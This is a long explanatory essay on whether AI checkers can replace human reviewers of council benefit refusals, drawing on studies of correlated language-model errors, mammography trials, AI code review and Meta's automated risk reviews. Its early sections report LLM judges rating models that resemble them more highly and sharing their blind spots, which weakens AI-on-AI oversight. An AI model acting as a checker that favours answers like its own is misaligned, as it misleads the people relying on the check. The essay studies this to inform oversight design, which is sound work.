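A benefits decision depends more on interpreting documents than on geometry, so studies of language models are closer to the council's problem. Kim and colleagues analysed how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on another, Helm. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

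When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, whose questions usually had more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. This measure is the share of matching answers among questions both models got wrong, so for yes/no decisions it would always be 100%. It is evidence that models go wrong for similar reasons, but it is not φ and cannot be put into the formula above.

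Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but the difference was fairly small. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for other factors, coming from the same company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. A council that buys the two best systems on the market may therefore get two that are wrong about the same cases.

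The overlap also affects people who try elsewhere after being rejected. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had picked at random, the share would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job at every firm, so correlated mistakes may not account for the whole difference.

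*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studies how similarity between models affects AI checkers. Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracy. They also count different wrong answers as disagreement and account for the models' confidence. A score of 0 means that two models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 is the maximum.

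Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this is legitimate, since capable judges resemble capable models, which deserve higher marks. But after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

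Self-preference therefore seems to be part of a wider tendency of models to accept answers that resemble their own. Using a different model as the checker removes the most extreme case, in which a model checks its own answers, but not the wider tendency. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. They found that mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models, but did not establish why.

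#### Follow-up studies in 2026

One response is to add more checkers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The average φ between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

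where *k* is the number of judges. Nine judges at φ = 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. If further judges were equally correlated, the total could never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many the council paid for.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On another set of questions, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%, because weaker judges with overlapping errors outvoted the best one. On the first set, even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

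Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. People disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable alternative readings, but differences in how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Kohli's comparable figure for human annotators was 5.79 effective votes, so people also share errors, though they seem to share fewer than the panel does on this task.

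*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models from three rival companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors (φ) averaged 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

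Across all the leading models in the study, φ averaged 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models, so choosing another company gave no advantage here. The evidence is mixed, though. Lu and colleagues found that checkers from other families helped more, and *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found that judges from the same family behaved more alike than judges from different ones, although the size of the difference varied greatly between tests. A different family is probably a sensible starting point, but choosing one doesn't replace measuring the overlap.

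The most independent pairs combined a leading model with a small open-weight one, where φ was only 0.07. It would be tempting to use the small model as the checker, but it was also much less accurate. When two systems have different error rates, *p* and *q*, the probability that both are wrong is

*pq* + φ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, leading models were wrong on about 11% of the pairs and small ones on about 34%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a rough comparison of the two possible checkers for a leading model:

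| Checker | φ | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's leading model | 0.42 | about 48% | about 6% |
| Small open-weight model | 0.07 | about 43% | about 33% |

The small model would miss slightly fewer errors but would wrongly dispute a third of the correct decisions. Independence is only useful if the checker is also competent. A checker who tossed a coin over each refusal would be independent of the council's system but would still miss about half of the mistakes.

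### How to test a checker

These studies used exam questions, CVs and comparisons of written answers, so the council can't infer from their figures how far (b) shares the decider's faults. The council needs to measure how often (b) misses the errors that the decider actually makes.

The checker's general accuracy can't replace that measurement. If 5% of the council's decisions are wrong, a checker that approves everything is 95% accurate but has a miss rate of 100%. Lu and colleagues propose a more informative figure, *verifier gain*, which is the percentage of accepted answers that are correct minus the percentage of all answers that are correct. In the earlier example, where the decider was right 95% of the time, 99.7% of the decisions accepted by an independent checker would be correct, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. With φ at 0.5, the gain would be only 2.2 points.

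The council should start the test with a random sample of past decisions and establish the right answer to each. Experienced caseworkers would have to do this carefully, and contact claimants when the file leaves a question open. The council shouldn't rely only on decisions that claimants successfully challenged, since people who gave up would be missing from the sample. It also shouldn't let another language model decide the right answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they shared the mistake.

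A sample used to estimate the checker's miss rate must contain enough errors. At an error rate of 5%, 2,000 decisions would include about 100 wrong ones, enough to estimate a miss rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. A sample of 200 would include only about 10, and the margin would be roughly 30 points. Planting errors would take less work, but Tsui's results suggest that models can correct many planted errors and still miss most of their own.

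The council should then run (b) as it would in practice, with the same documents, instructions and threshold for raising an objection. It can use the results to calculate (b)'s miss rate and false alarm rate. If (b) is wrong on 5% of all cases but misses 50% of the decider's errors, the two systems' errors overlap heavily, whatever the suppliers say about their technology.

An overall miss rate can hide a checker's most important weakness. Suppose the 100 errors are 60 misread figures and 40 payments that the decider wrongly counted as income. If (b) catches 57 of the misread figures but only 3 of the wrongly counted payments, its miss rate is 40% overall but over 90% for claimants in the tenant's position. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues note that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation φ can fall even as the majority's decisions become less reliable.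 They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share.

The results can also show which approvals need more than a second opinion. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a method for panels of AI judges that check factual claims. The method looks for signs that the judges are likely to miss the same false claims, and sends the risky approvals to a further check against evidence. When a refusal depends on a payment from a private individual, the council might similarly require someone to obtain evidence of what the payment was for before the refusal is approved, even if the two systems agree.

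A good test result can become outdated when a supplier updates its system, because the new model could make the same mistakes as the other supplier's. Customers sometimes don't notice these updates, so the council should require both suppliers by contract to announce them, and repeat the test after each one.

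## Two fields where AI has taken over part of the checking

Breast screening and software development both relied for years on a second person to catch what the first had missed. AI now does part of that second person's work in both fields, and researchers have followed the results across tens of thousands of real cases. Both fields show what happens when an organisation removes a human check, though neither matches the tenant's case exactly, because the first decision often came from a person rather than an AI system.

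### Double reading of mammograms

In most organised European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). If at least one of them flags it, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides whether to call the woman back for further tests, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. European guidelines recommend the second reading because it raises sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects.

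Reading screening mammograms is repetitive, and errors are rare. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, and that many programmes are short of radiologists. When cancer is present, though, even two readers often miss it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives detection rates of only about 70% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. The alternative to any AI arrangement is therefore a human check that takes up much of radiologists' time and still misses a substantial share of cancers.

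### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

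About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist. At that rate, 100 mammograms need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction, close to the 44.2% the trial measured.

So the trial removed the second radiologist from about nine mammograms in ten. The software could not clear a woman by itself, because one radiologist still read every mammogram. A second still read those the software rated riskiest.

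Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the detection and recall figures that *Augmentation or erosion?* collects from earlier analyses of the trial. The recall and false-positive figures cover only the first 80,033 women.

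| Measure | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for tests | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |

*Interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a woman has been given the all-clear and before her next screening, matter most for judging a checker. Some grew too quickly for anyone to have seen them, but others were visible and the readers missed them. The trial followed the women for two years to count them.

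Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so chance could easily explain the difference. The university's headline phrase, "fewer missed cancer cases", therefore goes further than the evidence. Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to test only whether AI-supported reading was worse by more than 20%. The upper end of the interval is 18% worse, which is within that margin, so AI-supported reading passed.

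The increase in cancers found at screening has much stronger statistical support, but its meaning is less clear. With about 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported reading found roughly 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those is called overdiagnosis. An expert panel is optimistic in its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. However, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

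The same uncertainty applies to the rise in sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or about 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group. This counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that did not need to be found.

MASAI also changed two things at once, removing most second readings and giving the remaining readers software that pointed to suspicious areas. The results therefore do not show that the second radiologist had contributed nothing, because the software's help may have made up for the loss of her contribution. But because the trial measured the whole arrangement, its results already include any harm from automation bias. If radiologists paid less attention to areas that the software left unmarked, the cancers they missed as a result would count against the AI group.

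Having a radiologist read every mammogram was probably important. *Performance across different versions* looked back at mammograms from the Norwegian programme, using what appears to be the same software as MASAI. The version with the same number as MASAI's gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms showing the other 13% or so. If the software had been allowed to clear every mammogram that scored 1 to 9, nobody would have read those mammograms. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, leaving about one detected cancer in 15 with a lower score.

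In the same study, the software gave its top score to about 45% of the mammograms of women who later developed interval cancers, all of whom the programme had cleared. A second reader, helped by a mark on the image, might have caught some of these cancers.

### AI in place of one of the two readers

In MASAI, the AI's assessment determined how much human attention each mammogram received. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an independent third reader and covered 55,000 women, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set limit, the mammogram went to the consensus meeting even when both radiologists had passed it.

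Because every mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could compare combinations of readings on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI together found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. All three readings together did better than two radiologists.

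ScreenTrustCAD removed a radiologist only in its analysis. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, which protected the women. The study therefore did not show whether a radiologist reads more or less carefully when she knows that the only other reader is an AI system rather than a human colleague.

"AI alone" also involves more people than the name suggests. When the AI flagged a mammogram, a consensus meeting still reviewed it before the programme recalled the woman. People would therefore still check the AI's false alarms, but no one would check the mammograms it didn't flag, including any where it had missed a cancer.

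Replacing a human reader with AI can also create new work for people. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated this on 275,900 past cases. The human workload fell by 30% to 45%, but the share of cases that needed arbitration, in which people settle disputed readings, rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

The effect of using AI also depends on which person it replaces. In the Danish data used in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced than the first and performed better on every measure of accuracy. The researchers therefore expected the programme to find fewer cancers when the AI replaced the second reader. Similarly, a council with a junior and a senior caseworker should expect to catch fewer mistakes if AI replaces the senior one. Replacing the senior caseworker is tempting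 because she costs more.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD with a Korean study in which a single radiologist had AI support. The combined detection ratio is 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55), but the review advises against using this figure because the three studies asked different questions. Results from ordinary practice agree with those of the trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls stayed about the same. PRAIM was not randomised, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

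### Code review when output doubled

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before it is merged into the main code. The colleague looks for mistakes and learns how the software is developing. Coding agents have made it much faster to write changes, but not to read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the target by April 2026, when active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

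The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

If 84% of pull requests had an AI review and 68% had a human one, at least 52% had both, and between 16% and 32% had only an AI review. AI review therefore replaced human review for that last group and supplemented it for most of the other pull requests.

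The remaining human review also became less thorough. He and colleagues call a review substantive if the reviewer wrote at least one comment. The share of pull requests with a substantive review fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without any comment stayed at about half. A reviewer may read a flawless change carefully and approve it without comment, so this measure probably understates how much people read. But the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers were running out of time.

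Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI code more readily than other code. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to receive a human review and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. The company eventually reduced its delays by letting more changes bypass substantive human review, including through automatic approval. Changes that still received such a review continued to wait longer than before.

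Other evidence suggests that the company isn't unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, which was already low, to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although an outsider's change would normally seem to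 need more scrutiny.

Some coding agents now also use an automated classifier, instead of the user, to approve individual actions while they work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in a company study, its classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while paid testers caught 13.6%.

### What a flat revert rate can show

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before, which suggests that AI reviewers did not let through a wave of obviously broken code. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed fairly flat, slipping from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weaker evidence, because a lenient reviewer merges good and bad changes alike.

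The revert rate is good evidence that nothing went suddenly and visibly wrong, but much weaker evidence about faults that take longer to notice. A developer reverts a change only after somebody has noticed the problem, traced it to that change and decided to undo it instead of writing a repair. The rate therefore leaves out security holes that no attacker has found yet, billing errors of a few pence that no customer has queried, and code that works today but that nobody will understand next year.

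The rate is also a share of a growing total. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while all pull requests rose about 1.8 times, so the share fell although the number of reverts grew. Many more harmless changes would lower the share even if the risky ones failed as often as before.

Bug fixes per developer rose about 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, but he and his colleagues can't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Developers were busier in general in the week after one of their AI-written changes, but not disproportionately busy with fixes, which is mildly reassuring. The researchers call this result only suggestive, because they couldn't see whether a later fix touched the same files.

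Even a perfect measure of defects would not show how much the AI reviewers contributed, because the coding tools improved, the volume tripled and the review process changed in the same months. No comparable group of developers kept full human review throughout. The AI reviewers may have caught many of the errors that people used to catch. Or human reviewers may never have caught many serious errors, in which case less human review would barely affect reverts, whatever the AI did.

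### Meta's product reviews

The social media company Meta has made a similar change with much less public evidence. Before Meta launches a new product or feature, it reviews the risks to users, such as threats to privacy or to children. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would complete a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements.

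Meta reportedly removed the requirement that a risk assessor approve every launch. How much human review remained is disputed. According to Allyn and Bond, the product team would generally decide whether a project went to a manual review. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that the system automates rules that people have written and sends the issues it flags to people.

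The difference between the two accounts matters because if the software selects which projects a person sees, the quality of the review depends on the software's rules, whereas if the product team selects them, it depends on people whom Meta judges partly by how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

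By March 2026, Meta was describing the programme more openly. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that AI does a first pass "in most cases", while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on new and serious problems. Meta aims to make manual processes the fallback. Some months earlier, it had cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams and told staff that automation had reduced the need for them, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

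Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures for them. Meta told Allyn and Bond that it audits automated decisions on projects that people have not assessed. Those audits could be valuable evidence if Meta published them, particularly if they recorded how often an auditor would have stopped a launch that the system allowed. Without published audits, outsiders have only the company's word that the new process finds as many risks as the old one.

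Better data might be hard to produce even with goodwill. If a new messaging feature makes it slightly easier for strangers to contact children, the harm may take years to emerge and have several other causes. People may never connect it to the questionnaire the product team filled in before launch.

### Why the screening evidence is stronger

Many cancers missed at screening are eventually discovered, an advantage that Meta's reviews almost entirely lack. A tumour that the readers overlooked may produce a lump a year later, and a doctor can then diagnose it without relying on the original reading. The MASAI researchers could therefore count cancers that neither the software nor the radiologists had noticed at the time. A wrongly refused benefit claim doesn't come to light in this way, so the council has to look for its errors.

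MASAI also had a control group. Women were randomly assigned to AI-supported reading, so the two groups should have been alike in age, health and everything else that affects cancer. Both groups attended the same programme in the same months, so a general improvement in equipment, for instance, would have helped both. The software company's developers worked under changing conditions, with no control group for comparison.

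A council could run a comparable trial by randomly assigning refusals to its present check or to a new arrangement with system (b), then establishing how many wrong refusals were missed in each group. The trial could be much smaller than MASAI, which needed 106,000 women to produce 93 interval cancers in its control group because fewer than two women in 1,000 had one. If 2% of the council's refusals were still wrong after its present check, a control group of about 4,650 refusals would contain 93 errors. The main expense would be investigating every refusal in both groups to find out which were wrong.

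Such a trial would still support only the arrangement it tested. MASAI started with two radiologists and left one on every case, so it does not directly support going from one caseworker to none. The "AI alone" result from ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to that step, but the consensus meeting could correct the AI only on mammograms it had flagged. If system (b) did not flag the tenant's refusal, her file would be in the same position as a mammogram that the AI had scored low.

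## What a human reviewer gives besides catching errors

Suppose the council tests an AI checker on 2,000 refusals of housing benefit, 100 of which are wrong. The best caseworker finds 40 of these errors. The AI checker finds 80, including those 40, and raises no more false alarms than she does. Both had the same files and could ask claimants the same questions. The council repeats the test and gets the same result. If it then replaces the caseworker with the AI checker, is anything lost?

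The result is invented to take error-catching out of the comparison, and it favours the machine more than real evidence is likely to. If the council kept the caseworker *instead of* the AI checker, 40 more people would go without money the law entitles them to. If it kept her *as well*, it would pay her salary without catching any more errors, and its decisions might become less accurate, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding people to an AI that outperformed them tended to make decisions worse.

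So the case for keeping the human reviewer must rest on something other than accuracy and must apply to the 1,900 people the council was right to refuse. Four arguments might meet both requirements.

### Answerability

- Someone must be able to justify a significant decision to the person it harms, and bear the consequences if it was wrong.
- Only a human being can do that.
- Nobody can do it for a decision that no human has reviewed.
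- Therefore a human must review every significant decision.

An AI checker can write a paragraph of reasons for confirming a refusal. But it can't lose its job or feel ashamed, and if it is wrong, the council can only adjust it or buy another. While drafting the first EU rule on automated decisions, the European Commission warned in 1992 that decision-makers might give too much weight to software that seemed objective and incontrovertible, and so abdicate their own responsibilities (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022, *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*).

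The council is accountable for the refusal even if no human reviewed it, so the premise that nobody can answer for an unreviewed decision is the weak one. The tenant can take the refusal to a tribunal, an ombudsman can criticise it, and voters can remove the councillors who bought the system.

A reviewer without real power may even make it harder to hold the right people responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The reviewer protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over. The caseworker with 96 seconds for each refusal is in this position. When the brother's loan comes to light, her manager can point to her approval, although he set the pace. Green makes the same criticism of policies that rely on human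 oversight.

An organisation can only answer for its decisions through people. If a tribunal asks why the council counted the loan as earnings, somebody has to explain, and the fact that two AI systems agreed doesn't explain it. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council linked human intervention to the ability to tell people, in detail and in a form they can understand, how a system processed their data. Penalties also depend on people. If the council is fined over the loan decision, the fine comes out of public money and changes nothing unless it worries someone who can alter the system. For Lazcoz and de Hert, accountability therefore means that a person takes control of the processing and can prove it.

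This seems right, but it doesn't restore the original conclusion. The person who answers must understand the system, control its settings and be able to reopen any refusal. The head of the benefits service can do all that without reading the tenant's file beforehand. It is also fairer to blame her than a caseworker who read the file but didn't choose the software or the workload.

### A hearing

- Before or soon after a significant decision, a person should be able to put her case to someone who can understand her situation.
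- An AI system cannot understand it in the way that matters.
- Therefore she should be able to put her case to a human.

The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinct because the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that this respects people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. A feature in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges compute rather than deliberate, so they cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument.

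That last claim is partly a prediction about how people react, which researchers can test. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments with American participants. In the first, each participant read one of three stories, in which John Smith is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied three things within each story, making 24 versions in all: whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

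The stories described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. In the bail story, for example, the judge and the algorithm were equally good at predicting whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. When the algorithm held a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. When the reasoning was easy to follow, it took the form of a flowchart that others could retrace.

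Participants rated human proceedings as fairer than algorithmic ones. But a hearing raised the ratings of both, so people did not regard talking to a machine as pointless. A hearing and an understandable decision both narrowed the gap, and an algorithm that offered them could seem as fair as a human who did not.

Chen and colleagues also found that beliefs about the decision-maker's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether the judge understood him. This is surprising, because the stories had presented the algorithm as very accurate. It suggests that many participants doubted that accuracy, and that a good public record might reassure them more than a sympathetic manner would. But the analysis was exploratory, and the participants were reading about a stranger, whereas the tenant would be talking about her own rent.

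A follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), added a third kind of court, in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation but keeps the final say. In two experiments with 7,651 participants in total, the human's presence closed the gap in perceived fairness, even when the human scrutinised the case only minimally. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated mixed decisions much like human ones, and purely automated ones as less fair.

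These results should worry anyone who wants to use perceived fairness as the standard. If people are as satisfied with a glance as with a careful review, a council could make its process look fair with 96 seconds of a caseworker's time. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues also call this risk "human-washing".

Still, the 2022 experiments support an objection to the premise about understanding. Perhaps the only understanding that matters is the ability to take in what someone says and let it affect the result. The AI checker in the thought experiment can do this. If the tenant writes that the payment was a loan, it asks for her brother's message about repayment and stops the refusal. If she adds that the rent is due on Friday, it moves her case up the queue, possibly faster than the caseworker would.

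The reply depends on the case of a claimant who was correctly refused. Nothing she says will change the result, so a listener whose only value is in improving the result has nothing to offer her. She may still want to speak to someone who knows what it is like to owe money, and who has to look at her while explaining why the council won't help. Whether a machine could ever replace that person depends on disputed questions about minds, which the council can't settle. While claimants have reasonable doubts, it is safer to offer them a person.

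However, the hearing is for the claimant's benefit, so she can turn it down. A claimant who would rather type her explanation at midnight than discuss her family with an official loses nothing by being offered one.

### Discretion

- Rules sometimes produce an unacceptable result in a case that their authors did not foresee.
- Recognising such a case takes moral judgement, which a human has and an AI checker lacks.
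- A human who may depart from the rules will mostly do so in the right cases.
- Therefore a human with that power should review the decisions.

Suppose a claimant's income is £4 above the monthly limit because she covered a colleague's shifts during a family funeral, and she will lose her flat without the benefit. The refusal follows the rules, so it counts as one of the 1,900 correct refusals in the council's test, and stopping it would have counted as a false alarm. The AI checker's excellent result therefore does not measure how well it would handle her case.

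Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* uses "conscience" to mean the ability to see that a mechanically correct outcome is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way around it. According to the article, most cases hardly need it, but one that seems purely routine can turn out to need it. This is a problem for any plan to give people only the exceptional cases, because a person or a system has to recognise those cases first. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision.

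The most serious doubt is whether people depart from the rules in the right cases, since discretion also lets in bias and inconsistency. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives the example of American federal judges, who had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a very simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. In other studies that Huq cites, probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. A caseworker might similarly make an exception for a polite claimant who reminds her of her sister, but not for one who shouts.

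Sentencing judges could be harsher as well as more lenient, but the council could partly remedy this problem by allowing exceptions only in the claimant's favour. The council could also require caseworkers to give written reasons whenever they grant or refuse an exception, and compare each caseworker's record with her colleagues'. Some favouritism would remain. But a system without discretion would refuse everyone in the funeral claimant's position, and treating them all alike would do little to help them.

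Discretion is also useful beyond the single case. A caseworker who meets the same hardship every month can report that the limit itself is badly set, and changing it would help people who never asked for an exception. An AI checker could help by listing every refusal within £10 of the limit. People with authority over the rule have to decide whether to move the limit, because that is a question about how to share public money. Even Huq considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or other normative component. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many benefit decisions have such a component.

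### Dignity

- A decision that shapes someone's life should treat her as a person, and not merely as a collection of data.
- A decision that machines alone make and check treats her merely as a collection of data.
- Therefore a human must take part.

This argument goes back to the French law of 1978. When the European Commission proposed a Community-wide rule in 1990, it wrote that powerful institutions were building extensive profiles of individuals, and that if they decided solely on someone's "data shadow", that person could no longer influence decisions that mattered to him. The proposal led to Article 15 of the 1995 directive.

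The legal scholar Lee Bygrave read Article 15 as expressing a fear that machine determinism threatens human dignity. Others called it the "Kafkaesque provision", after Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which an unreasoning authority arrests Joseph K. The provision had little practical effect, because authorities rarely enforced it and organisations could easily get around it.

Lazcoz and de Hert find two concerns in this history. One is that officials abdicate responsibility, which belongs to the argument from answerability. The other is that citizens lose influence. On their reading, "dignity resides in the action of exercising influence", and having a human on the organisation's side matters because it lets the affected person contest the decision. Dignity then looks more like the reason a hearing matters than a separate reason for human review.

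Huq rejects the premise that it is machines that deprive people of dignity. In systems that process large numbers of people, such as welfare, a human official may rank someone in a few minutes, discuss her failings in front of a stranger, or simply take a dislike to her. An impersonal machine may be easier to bear, especially for people on benefits, who already face stigma. Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Kafka's novel arguably supports him, since the officials who torment Joseph K. are human.

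One reply is that dignity concerns a person's standing, not her comfort. On this view, a community owes its members another human being's attention before it takes away their income, however that attention feels. No survey could refute this, but it is hard to defend for every refusal of a claim. It would force a human reviewer on claimants who would rather not have one, and a caseworker who only glanced at the file would meet the requirement without giving the claimant real attention. The view is more persuasive for decisions that condemn someone, such as a criminal sentence or a finding of fraud, than for a calculation that someone's income exceeds a limit.

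### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He argues that none supports a general right. He tentatively proposes a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision* instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, although he leaves much of the detail for later work.

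He limits the proposal to state decisions that officials make in large numbers and that have enough past data to support good predictions. These include welfare decisions but not many civil and criminal trials.

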